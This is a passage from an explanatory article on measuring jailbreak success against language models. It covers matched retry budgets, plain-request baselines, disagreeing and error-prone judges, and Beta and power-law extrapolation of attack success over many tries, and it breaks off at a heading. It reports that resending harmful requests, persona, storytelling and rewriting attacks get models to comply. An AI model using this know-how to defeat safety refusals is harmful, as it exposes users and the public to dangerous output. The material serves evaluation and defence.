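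To check that the results didn't depend on a few unusual requests, He and colleagues recalculated the curves on 2,000 random resamples of the requests. The general pattern held, but the intervals for some attacks overlapped, and the researchers warn against treating small gaps as real differences in rank. They didn't rerun the attacks, so the intervals leave out variation between runs. The intervals also leave out disagreement between judges, which could matter a good deal. Changing the attacker's model raised one attack's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, so the exact figures describe particular set-ups more than types of attack.

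Nguyen and colleagues found a sharper reversal between two attacks on Vicuna. A storytelling attack with one response per request scored 32%, against 64% for a rewriting attack that ran five searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave the storytelling attack five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search of five rounds, storytelling scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The cut also removed the rewriting attack's extra starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the response budget. Even so, it shows that a researcher could easily make either attack look better without changing its prompts.

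### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, sets two conditions for a fair comparison of success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its own quantity accurately. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Adding patients wouldn't make that comparison fair.

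The paper's main example of the mistake is a 2023 study of Llama 2, in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 randomness settings, used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392, and counted the request as a success if that response passed. The established method searched for 500 steps and then produced one response. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would credit the established method with the best of 392 of its 500 candidates.

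They then reran the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 samples at each setting. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 tries succeeded rose as the settings became more random. The 2023 study had credited the settings themselves with making the model more vulnerable. In the rerun, more random settings mostly spread the model's failures over more requests, with each request failing less often, so repeated tries were more likely to succeed at least once.

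Papers also use "attack success rate" for different quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists three common definitions: the average over all attempts, the share of requests where at least one repeated attempt worked, and the share where at least one variant of the attack worked.

Suppose a tester makes ten tries on each of 100 requests. Exactly one try works on each of 50 requests, and no try works on the rest. The average success rate over all tries is 5%, but ASR@10, the share of requests where at least one of ten tries works, is 50%. If the ten tries on each request used the same ten templates, and each template worked on five requests, the best single template would also score 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers that use the label "Top-1" both for the best single template and for success with any template.

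Luo and Han handle this by fixing the total number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with many variants gets fewer repeats of each. Publishing the log of individual attempts would help even more, because readers could calculate whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough.

### Retrying the plain request

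Retrying is itself an attack, so a test needs to show how much better a jailbreak does than retrying alone. The simplest way is to compare it with sending the unmodified request as many times as the jailbreak is allowed to call the model, with the same settings and judge.

Many studies send the unmodified request once and compare the result with that of a jailbreak that had dozens of tries. In one large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on Llama 2 7B, which the study ranked among the safest models. Most of the others scored below 60% on that model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 requests unmodified 50 times and got 83%. This doesn't prove that jailbreaks are useless, because the two studies used different judges, many of the requests weren't clearly harmful, and the 83% came from a randomness setting of 2.0, far above the default of 0.8 that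 Nguyen and colleagues used.

Luo and Han gave the plain request the same budget as each group of attacks, on 100 JailbreakBench requests and six models. The plain request's average success rate rose from 22.67% with five tries to 36.83% with 80, and most of that increase came from older or weaker models. On Vicuna it rose from 58% to 98%, higher than any of the four attacks in the 80-try group, although each of those attacks used a language model to write its prompts. On GPT-4o it rose only from 7% to 11%, while the best attack in that group succeeded 87% of the time.

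The matched baseline can also show that an attack works less well than the plain request. Three well-known persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, scored 0% on GPT-4o with five tries, while the plain request scored 7%. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers have trained newer models against fixed personas, and they dropped the whole group from their later tests.

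Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the results for each request as well as the totals. If a jailbreak succeeds on 60% of requests and asking plainly succeeds on 40%, the jailbreak may have added 20 successes per 100 requests and lost none, or it may have added 50 and lost 30. The second case is more dangerous because an attacker could use both methods.

The *Fair ASR* study's main results include no plain-retry baseline for its fixed templates and rewriting attacks. All its target models picked the most likely token every time, so repeating an identical prompt would have achieved nothing. That is a reasonable choice for comparing attacks, but when a chat product allows some randomness, any user can attack it by resending the same prompt. Testers who want to describe the product should run the baseline at the product's randomness setting.

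### Judges that disagree

Even with equal budgets and a matched baseline, the success rate depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored the translation attack and seven others in three ways. They searched for stock refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and had a language model, Qwen3-30B, apply StrongREJECT's written instructions.

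The translation attack scored 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. Of the eight attacks, it ranked first with two of the judges and last with Qwen3. The storytelling attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3, so neither of these two judges is consistently stricter than the other.

The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% comes partly from how the test chose among several answers and partly from how it judged them. Phrase matching counted a request as a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase. For the classifier, a separate scoring model picked one answer to submit. For Qwen3, the test used the highest score it had given.

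The same thing happened without any jailbreak. For the unchanged requests that Llama 2 answered 100 times each, the success rate was 50% according to Qwen3, 80% according to the classifier and 100% according to phrase matching. One of the researchers also read the answers and estimated about 42%, using their own sense of what counted as success. This informal check is some reassurance that Qwen3's 50% isn't wildly wrong.

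A judge can also favour one model or attack over another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result of a single-try test as

expected reported rate = T × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. They describe two models that are equally unsafe, with a = 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One model gets a reported rate of 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Two models with the same judge and the same judge accuracy can therefore look quite different when they aren't.

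Chouldechova and colleagues describe another team's published results in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer.

Judging errors can also make a model look safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 responses as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small model agreed with the reference judge on 78% of responses but never used the compliant label. Most of the responses were plain refusals, so a judge could score well by getting those right.

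The small models usually labelled compliant answers as evasive. Bin Safi thinks this is because the instructions define evasive answers as ones that drift into fiction or general education, and several of the attacks ask for harmful content in exactly that form. The study is a single-author preprint, and its reference judge is another language model. Human labellers in the same study found more compliance than the reference did, 27.1% against 16.5% on one sample, so the small models were probably even further off than the main comparison suggests. The study recommends printing how many times the judge used each label, which takes almost no effort. A count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones would be a reason to distrust the judge.

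### How false successes build up

Retries make judge errors worse. A judge that wrongly accepts a failed response with probability f gets K chances to do so on each request. If its mistakes are independent, the formula for repeated tries applies to them as well:

P(at least one false success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − f)^K

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the judge mistakes a refusal for a success 1% of the time (f = 1%), and each request gets 50 tries. The judge would report a success on about 39.5% of requests even if the model refused every try.

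Measured error rates can be higher than 1%. For FAR.AI's technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), staff labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, then rechecked, blind, every case where they had disagreed with the automatic judge. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes overall, and 7.6% on requests about chemical threats. It also missed 23.6% of real successes. These error rates are respectable for a test with one try per request, but if mistakes were independent, a false-success rate of 2.3% would give a perfectly safe model an ASR of about 21% at ten tries, 50% at 30 and 90% at 100.

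In practice the total should be lower, because the judge's mistakes tend to cluster on particular requests or styles of answer. If a model repeats the same short refusal 100 times, the judge is unlikely to mislabel the hundredth after labeling the others correctly. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the risk than for estimating its size. The problem is worst for the safest models, because almost all of their responses are failed attempts that the judge could count as successes. With f = 1% and 50 tries, the formula gives a score of nearly 40% to a model that never complies and about 97% to one with a true ASR of 95%.

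Missed successes distort results less when the attacker gets many tries than when each request gets only one, because the attacker has more chances to produce another success. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the attacker gets 90 tries, a judge that misses 23.6% of real successes would report a success rate of about 50% when the true rate is 60%. With one try per request, the same judge would count a jailbreak that worked on every request as succeeding on only about 76% of them, just over the three-quarters threshold that FAR.AI uses to call a jailbreak universal. If the same error rate applied to its main tests, FAR.AI has probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, and its finding of none in two models is slightly less certain.

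When a test stops at the first response the judge accepts, false successes can distort the ASR even after a hand check. Suppose p = 1%, the limit is 90 tries, and the judge accepts every real success but also 1% of failures. The test reports an ASR of about 84%. Reading the accepted responses confirms only about half of them, or 42% of all requests, while the true figure is 60%. The hand check comes out too low because the test stopped at false successes on some requests that would have produced a real success later. An actual attacker would read the useless answer and keep trying.

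For this reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several judged successes per request instead of stopping at the first. Its audit of four automatic judges used 6,642 human-labelled responses from five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human labels covered only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the audit tested the difficult cases. The judges would do much better on a normal mixture with plenty of obvious refusals, but the difficult cases are the ones that decide an attack success rate.

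The audit also found that random variation, which can involve up to 10,000 tries per request, benefits more from false successes than other attacks do. This weakens the most striking result in the *Fair ASR* study, where random variation overtook tree search at 100 tries, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. When human readers checked a Llama Guard judge for *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of conversational jailbreak tests, they found it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Some of the late gains for random variation may be real, but finding out how many would require reading the responses.

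However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for false successes and found that repeated sampling still did far better than a single try. Most runs had produced several harmful responses per request, so one mistake by the judge rarely changed the outcome. False successes are a serious problem mainly when the model rarely gives in.

Successes that come late in a run are the most suspect. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a study of language models solving mathematics problems, found that the more samples a model needed before an answer passed the checker, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. Its formulas also apply to jailbreak tests. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes (f = 1%). If one try in five is judged a success, only about 4% of those successes are false, but if one try in 50 is, about half are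 false.

Showing that a judge is accurate enough for a large budget takes a lot of labelling. To keep false successes below 5% of requests at 100 tries, f must be no more than about 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 failed responses. To show this, a tester would need to label roughly 6,000 failures by hand and find that the judge made no mistakes. FAR.AI's sample, which is careful by the standards of the field, had 600 responses in total.

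It usually takes less work to have the automatic judge screen every response and a person read only those it accepts. If the person rejects a response, the attack continues with whatever budget remains. A test with 100 requests might need a few hundred readings. For harmful subjects that require expertise, such as biology, the reader has to be an expert in the subject. FAR.AI says its labellers were experts in attacking models but not in the harmful subjects. The person won't see real successes that the judge rejected, so the tester should also label a random sample of the responses the judge rejected.

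If nobody can read every claimed success, the tester can estimate the judge's precision (the share of its accepted responses that are real successes) and multiply the ASR by it, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. This works reasonably well for a total, but it can't show which requests succeeded. The precision also has to be measured with the same attacks, models and budget as the test. Precision measured on single tries will be too high for a test that allows 100, because extra tries bring in more false successes.

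The check should also cover how the test picks its best answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the one good result out of several than at comparing two. A jailbreak test that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 responses relies on its judge for the harder task.

Some attacks use a judge's scores to decide what to try next. If the same judge also decides the final result, the search may find answers that exploit its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues admit this weakness in their own study, where Qwen3-30B helped guide two of the attacks it later scored. A tester can avoid the problem by using one judge inside the attack and another to report the result, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

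## Estimating success over many retries from few samples

An attacker with a simple script can send the same harmful request thousands of times, and few testers can afford to match that. A test with 100 requests and ten types of attack takes 100,000 target calls at 100 tries per combination and 10 million at 10,000 tries, and the judge has to score every response. Testers therefore run perhaps a hundred tries per combination and estimate from the results what the attack success rate (ASR) would be with more tries.

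If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Applying this formula to the average p across a list of requests can give a badly wrong estimate, even if each request follows the formula exactly, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1.9% of tries for half of the requests and 0.1% for the other half. The average is 1%, and a tester who puts 1% into the formula will predict an ASR of 63% at 100 tries and nearly 100% at 1,000. The true figures are 47% and 82%. After 100 tries the attack has succeeded on about 85% of the easy requests but only 10% of the hard ones, so most later tries go to hard requests.

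If the requests differ in difficulty, pooling them in this way overestimates the ASR at every budget above one try, because unequal difficulty lowers the ASR for a given average success rate per try. Raising an easy request's rate from 10% to 20% adds almost nothing at 100 tries, because the attack would almost certainly have succeeded anyway, so the gain can't make up for a hard request whose rate is near zero.

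A tester might instead estimate each request's rate separately, apply the formula to each one and average the results. This errs the other way, by underestimating success. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Some of those requests really have a rate of one in 500, and 100 tries weren't enough to show it.

If a request fails on all 100 tries, nobody can tell from that alone whether its true success rate is one in 500 or one in 50,000, but the results for all the requests together give some indication. If many requests succeeded once or twice, some that never succeeded probably would have with a few hundred more tries. To use this information, statisticians assume that the success rates follow some smooth distribution and fit that distribution to the success counts.

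### The Beta model

The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over success rates p from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β). Near p = 0, the curve behaves like p^(α − 1), so a small α means many requests have success rates very close to zero.

The quantity to work out is the remaining failure rate, 1 − ASR@N, which is the share of requests with no success after N tries. A request with rate p fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, so the remaining failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution. The calculation is easy because the Beta curve is proportional to

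p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and multiplying it by (1 − p)^N only changes the second exponent to β + N − 1. In other words, after N failed tries the requests that remain follow another Beta distribution, with β + N in place of β. Their average chance of success on the next try is therefore

α ÷ (α + β + N)

which falls as N grows. No request has become harder, but the easier ones have dropped out. Multiplying together the chances of failure at each step gives the exact result:

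1 − ASR@N = [β ÷ (α + β)] × [(β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1) ÷ (α + β + N − 1)]

For large N this product gets close to a much simpler expression,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Mathematicians call this kind of decline a power law. When all requests have the same rate, each extra try removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Under a power law, it takes a fixed *multiple* of tries to do that.

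If α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the mean success rate is 1%, but about a quarter of the requests have a rate below 0.1%, and about 8% have one below 0.01%.

| Tries per request (N) | ASR if every request has a 1% rate | ASR under the Beta model | Average chance on the next try, among requests with no success yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 0.33% |
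| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 93.0% | 0.005% |

At ten tries the two models are almost indistinguishable, so a tester who stopped there could not know that they differ by more than 20 percentage points at 1,000 tries.

In this example, both the separate-rates method and pooling would be far from the true ASR of 78% at 1,000 tries. With 100 tries per request, about 57% of the requests would show no success, so the separate-rates method would predict an ASR of about 43%. Pooling would predict nearly 100%.

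The power-law shortcut is accurate only when the number of tries, N, is well above β. Here β is 49.5, so at 100 tries the shortcut gives 30% instead of the exact 43%. At 1,000 tries it gives 77.8%, which is close enough. The exact product works for any N and can be computed in a spreadsheet.

Halving the remaining failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many tries, which is twice as many for α = 1, four times as many for α = 0.5 and about 76 times as many for α = 0.16. An attack with a small α may therefore look strong on the first try and improve very little with retries.

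### Why the average follows a power law

Researchers found the power law in real data before anyone had explained it. One group saw it when language models attempted the same mathematics problems many times, and another saw it in jailbreak tests that sent many randomly altered copies of each request. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem or request should fall exponentially, by the same fraction with every try.

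They replotted both datasets with a separate curve for each item. The jailbreak data covered 159 HarmBench requests and several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Each request's failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, while the average across requests followed a power law. Both can be true if a small share of requests have extremely low success rates, because those requests make up nearly all of the remaining failures after many attempts.

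Schaeffer and colleagues then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the distribution of success rates behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. The Beta distribution is one case, with b = α. The rest of the distribution hardly matters at large budgets, so it makes little difference whether the easy requests succeed on 20% or 60% of tries.

Their explanation also covers Llama 3 8B, where the ASR rose faster than any power law allows. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the budget, so no very hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

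The requests that matter most have success rates too low for the test to measure. With 100 tries, any success rate much below 1% will usually show up as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many requests fall in that unmeasured range and choose a distribution that puts the same share of requests there. On artificial data with a known exponent, this recovered the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the ASR curve on logarithmic axes.

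*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) details further problems with the straight-line method. The points on the curve all come from the same set of tries, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others, but the fit treats them all alike. The power law may also not yet hold at the retry counts the tester can measure, in which case the line will follow an early part of the curve that is a poor guide to the later part.

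### How well the extrapolation works

The most direct test of the Beta model on jailbreaks comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used the same 159 HarmBench requests and tested twelve combinations of three attack types (random alterations of the text, and two that use a trained model to write or extend prompts), two target models and two judges. For each combination they collected 10,000 tries per request to find the true ASR at 1,000 tries. They then predicted that figure using only 100 of those tries per request.

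Their method fits α and β to the number of successes on each request. It works with the raw counts, so it treats "0 out of 100" as evidence of a low rate and not as a rate of exactly zero. The prediction then starts from the measured ASR at the small budget n and uses only α to carry it forward:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Starting from a measured value removes the need for β and corrects for some of the mismatch between the real distribution and a Beta curve.

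Across the twelve combinations, the Beta method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that estimates each request's rate separately. For random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the true ASR at 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The Beta method predicted 89.4%, and the separate-rates method predicted 77.2%.

These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because the true ASR at 1,000 tries was above 88% in nine of the twelve combinations, which left little room to overestimate it. The errors are larger as a share of the remaining failures. In one combination the true ASR was 99.3% and the prediction was 99.8%. The error was half a point, but the predicted failure rate (0.2%) was less than a third of the true one (0.7%).

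The predictions also tended to be too low, in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues mention this bias and leave its cause to later work. The largest error was for random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini with a language model as judge, where the prediction was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Underestimates are more worrying in a safety test because they make the model look safer than it is.

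The Beta curve passed a check of its fit to the observed counts for nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. The poor fits had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. A pass isn't strong evidence of a good fit, because 159 requests can't reveal small departures from the curve, and departures at rates near zero are the ones that matter at large budgets.

A given attack may also never succeed on some requests, for instance because a filter always blocks them. The Beta model doesn't allow for that, and predicts an ASR that eventually reaches 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of unbreakable requests, so that the ASR levels off at 1 − π. This is sensible, but a test with 100 tries can hardly distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000, so π is mostly a guess.

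The method can also work in reverse, estimating how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given ASR, which a tester can compare directly with the number a product allows. From 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted how many tries a 95% ASR would take in three combinations. They predicted 466 tries where the actual number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

The estimated number of tries becomes very unstable when α is small. The attack that adds model-written text to the request had an α of about 0.16 on GPT-4.1-mini and an ASR of 66.9% at 200 tries. Extrapolating to 95% gives 27 million tries, but with α = 0.18 the estimate falls to about 7 million. Neither estimate is reliable, so a tester in this position should say only that the attack is unlikely to reach 95% within any budget the test has covered.

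(The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly. Its own formula gives the opposite.)

### Where to spend the tries

A tester with a fixed number of calls to the target model has to choose between more requests and more tries on each. Feng and colleagues compared several splits of the same total. With about 8,000 calls, 50 tries on each of 159 requests gave an average error of 2.15 points, slightly lower than the 2.27 from 200 tries on each of 40 requests. With about 800 calls, ten tries on each of 80 requests gave the lowest average error, 2.98 points. In simulations with plenty of requests, about ten tries on each also worked best.

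That advice suits the attacks in the study, which succeeded fairly often. In the simulations, the average success rate was 9% per try. On a model where the average is 0.1%, ten tries on each of 100 requests would give about one success in total, which is too few to fit a distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues suggest always giving the next try to the request that looks hardest or, among equally hard requests, to the one with the fewest tries so far. They reason that knowing whether an easy request succeeds on 25% or 75% of tries barely helps predict success over many tries. They also calculated that, for a simplified estimator, the ideal allocation for predicting the ASR at N tries peaks at requests with a success rate near 1 ÷ 2N. For 1,000 tries, a tester would concentrate on requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries and use almost no tries on those that succeed 1% of the time.

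Nobody knows in advance which requests those are, so the real procedure only approximates the ideal. It did much better than an even split on artificial data with many easy requests and a few very hard ones. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty separating the benefit of the sampling from the benefit of the better fit.

Stopping at the first success has a similar effect, since it moves effort towards the hard requests. The Beta fit can handle the resulting unequal numbers of tries, whereas dividing successes by tries would give a rate of 50% to a request that happened to succeed on its second try.

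All of these methods assume independent tries, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that change in response to earlier failures. The estimates therefore apply to an attacker who resends a prompt or varies it randomly, but not to one who rewords it after reading each refusal. For an attack that adapts, a tester has to run the full budget or say that the result only covers the budget tested. The estimates also assume that nothing interrupts the attacker, so if an account is banned after ten flags, the ASR at 1,000 tries is irrelevant for that account.

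### Attacks mixed into ordinary traffic

A company may want to know how likely it is that at least one jailbreak succeeds among all the prompts its service receives in a week, most of which are harmless. Feng and colleagues extend their model to this case by assuming that each prompt is harmful with probability h and that harmless prompts never count as successes.

If an attacker keeps working on one harmful request, the only change is that N prompts contain about N × h attempts:

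chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − C × (N × h)^(−α)

If 1% of prompts are harmful, 100,000 prompts contain about 1,000 attempts. With the earlier values of α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%.

If each harmful prompt instead targets a different request chosen at random, the ordinary formula with the average rate becomes correct. A thousand harmful prompts with an average rate of 1% will then almost certainly include at least one success, because no hard request uses up many attempts. The same measurements can therefore support both a 78% chance of success for an attacker who needs one particular answer and a nearly 100% chance of at least one harmful answer for a company that wants none.

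The assumption about harmless prompts is optimistic when a real judge counts the jailbreaks. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a jailbreak, the 99,000 harmless prompts in this example will produce about 99 false alarms.

Two other papers extrapolate over new requests instead of retries, because a company tests a few thousand prompts but then serves millions or billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, and extends the trend in the highest of those probabilities to larger deployments. Its successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a chance of harm above some threshold. Its test used 309 prompts in 25 wordings each. Of the resulting 7,725 prompts, 30% were used for fitting and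 70% stood in for later use.

Both kinds of forecast assume that the new prompts resemble the tested ones. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose past conversations a company can sample, but an attacker deliberately chooses unusual prompts.

### The dispute over very large budgets

Under the Beta model, the exponent α stays the same as the budget grows. Two 2026 papers dispute this for different reasons.

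Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that growth can cross over from polynomial, meaning a power law, to exponential. Their statistical argument concerns the safest request, the one with the highest chance of a safe answer on each try. If some requests come arbitrarily close to being perfectly safe, the remaining failure rate follows a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, then for large N

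1 − ASR@N ≈ constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where ν depends on how many requests are close to the safest one, and μ on how unsafe the safest one is. With a minimum chance of 10% per try, the remaining failure rate can't exceed 0.9^N, which is below 0.003% at 100 tries. The exponential factor soon overwhelms the power law.

Their measurements fit this account. On Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, many AdvBench requests were almost perfectly safe without an attack. Under a strong attack, even the safest requests had only about a 90% chance of a safe answer per try, and the ASR climbed exponentially. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack. In some plots, the curves go flat once the remaining failure rate reaches about one in 1,000, which Halder and colleagues attribute to numerical limits in their code. The evidence for the exponential part therefore comes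 from a fairly short stretch of each curve.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the curve never follows a fixed power law before the exponential part, which comes from the size of the test set. Its model replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with success rates very close to zero than a Beta distribution with a small α, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as the budget grows.

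He tested this on two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 400 AdvBench requests and 10,000 random variations of each. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and never leveled off. The Beta model's exponent also rises until N is well past β, so the evidence against that model is the missing plateau, not the early rise.

His explanation of the crossover is simple arithmetic. In a test with P requests, the remaining failure rate is an average of P exponential curves. Once N is large enough, all of them have fallen to almost nothing except the curve for the hardest request, and the average becomes

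(1 − p_min)^N ÷ P

where p_min is that request's success rate. This is a pure exponential, and it appears whatever the wider population of harmful requests looks like. When Biroli recalculated the curve on random subsets of his 400 requests, each subset followed the population's curve for a while and then broke away, and the larger subsets broke away later. A real minimum success rate, shared by all requests, would put the break at about the same budget every time.

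The two accounts are mathematically compatible. A finite list always has a hardest request, so Halder and colleagues' condition for exponential growth holds for any list on which every request can succeed. The accounts differ on whether new requests would be harder than the hardest one on the list. Biroli's subsets suggest that they would, at least for his attack and his models. But he says his model doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step, which are the attacks Halder and colleagues studied. A strong enough attack may leave no very hard requests at all, in which case the exponential growth is real. Repeating the subset check on data from strong attacks would probably settle much of the disagreement.

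Judge errors can produce the same shape, because a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of refusals gives every request an apparent success rate of at least 1%. This may have happened in Biroli's data. His main judge counted at least 90 successes in 10,000 tries for each of the 400 requests on the smaller Qwen model. In a human check of 500 responses, only 14% of those this judge had flagged were harmful. With HarmBench's stricter classifier, 79% of flagged responses were harmful, and five requests never succeeded.

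Biroli repeated his extrapolations with the stricter labels, and the log-normal model still did better than the Beta model. On his main labels, the predicted remaining failure rate beyond the fitted range was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model on the two Qwen versions. But his fit used 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of 100 variations), far more than the 100 tries most testers can make, and it isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain with only 100.

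Feng and colleagues' published figures also give his view some support. For random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, the remaining failure rate was 16.7% at 200 tries and 7.4% at 1,000. Their fitted α of 0.37 implies about 9.2% at 1,000. In all six combinations they report at both numbers of tries for that model, failures fell faster than the fitted α implies. That would also explain why their predictions of success tended to be too low.

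The dispute should matter little for most tests. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. It seems reasonable to use the Beta model up to about ten times the tested budget, the range Feng and colleagues checked, and to treat its estimate as probably a little low unless some requests are truly unbreakable. Beyond that range, the choice of distribution affects the estimate as much as the data do.

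### When no try succeeds

The safest models often produce no successes at all, and then there is nothing to fit. The tester can still work out how high the success rate might be. Setting the chance of n failures in a row equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no successes in 100 tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3% per try. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

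That sounds reassuring until the attacker gets retries as well. A rate of 3% gives an attacker with 100 tries of their own about a 95% chance of success. In general, the upper bound for an attacker with N tries is

1 − 0.05^(N ÷ n)

| Failures observed on one request (n) | Bound for 1 try | Bound for 10 tries | Bound for 100 tries | Bound for 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | about 100% |
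| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

The bound depends only on the ratio of the attacker's tries to the tester's. To show that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success on a particular request, the tester needs about 58 times as many tries as the attacker gets, and all of them must fail. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, that means about 58,000 target calls on one request.

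Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with one try on each of 50 requests, and none succeeded. This result rules out only average success rates above about 6% per try, and a 6% rate would allow an ASR above 99% at 100 tries. The result was therefore compatible with the 50% ASR they measured with that many tries.

Pooling the failures from many requests gives a tighter bound on the ASR for the whole list. If all 100 tries fail on each of 100 requests, those 10,000 failures limit the average success rate to 0.03% per try. For a given average, the ASR is highest when every request has the same success rate, so the ASR at 1,000 tries is at most 26%. Any single request could still have a success rate of nearly 3% per try, so the pooled bound doesn't help someone who cares about one especially dangerous request.

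If other requests on the list did succeed, the Beta model gives an estimate between "never" and the worst case. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, a request that has failed 100 times has an average chance of 0.33% of succeeding on the next try. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 23% in the next 100 tries and about 64% in the next 1,000. The separate-rates method gives 0% for both, while under the 95% bound they could be as high as 95% and nearly 100%.

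A judge that misses real successes also raises the upper bound. If it misses about a quarter of them, as FAR.AI's judge did, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to roughly 4 ÷ n.

The same rule applies to searches for jailbreaks. On the two models where FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations produced no universal jailbreak, the share of such combinations that would work universally could still be as high as 0.3%, which would give someone who tried another 1,000 up to a 95% chance of finding one. The true chance may be far lower or even zero. The bound covers only combinations of the same kind, so a technique outside FAR.AI's collection could still work on the first try.

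## Limits on prompt length and form

A test that limits the number of tries also has to limit how much text each try can contain. Testers set this length cap in tokens because models read text in tokens and providers ration and bill by them. *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide from AI Toolbox, which sells a ChatGPT add-on, gives OpenAI's rule of thumb as about 75 English words per 100 tokens. Code and other languages usually need more tokens per word. Each model family also splits text differently, so a prompt that fits under a 4,000-token cap on one model may exceed it on another.

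### What uses up the tokens

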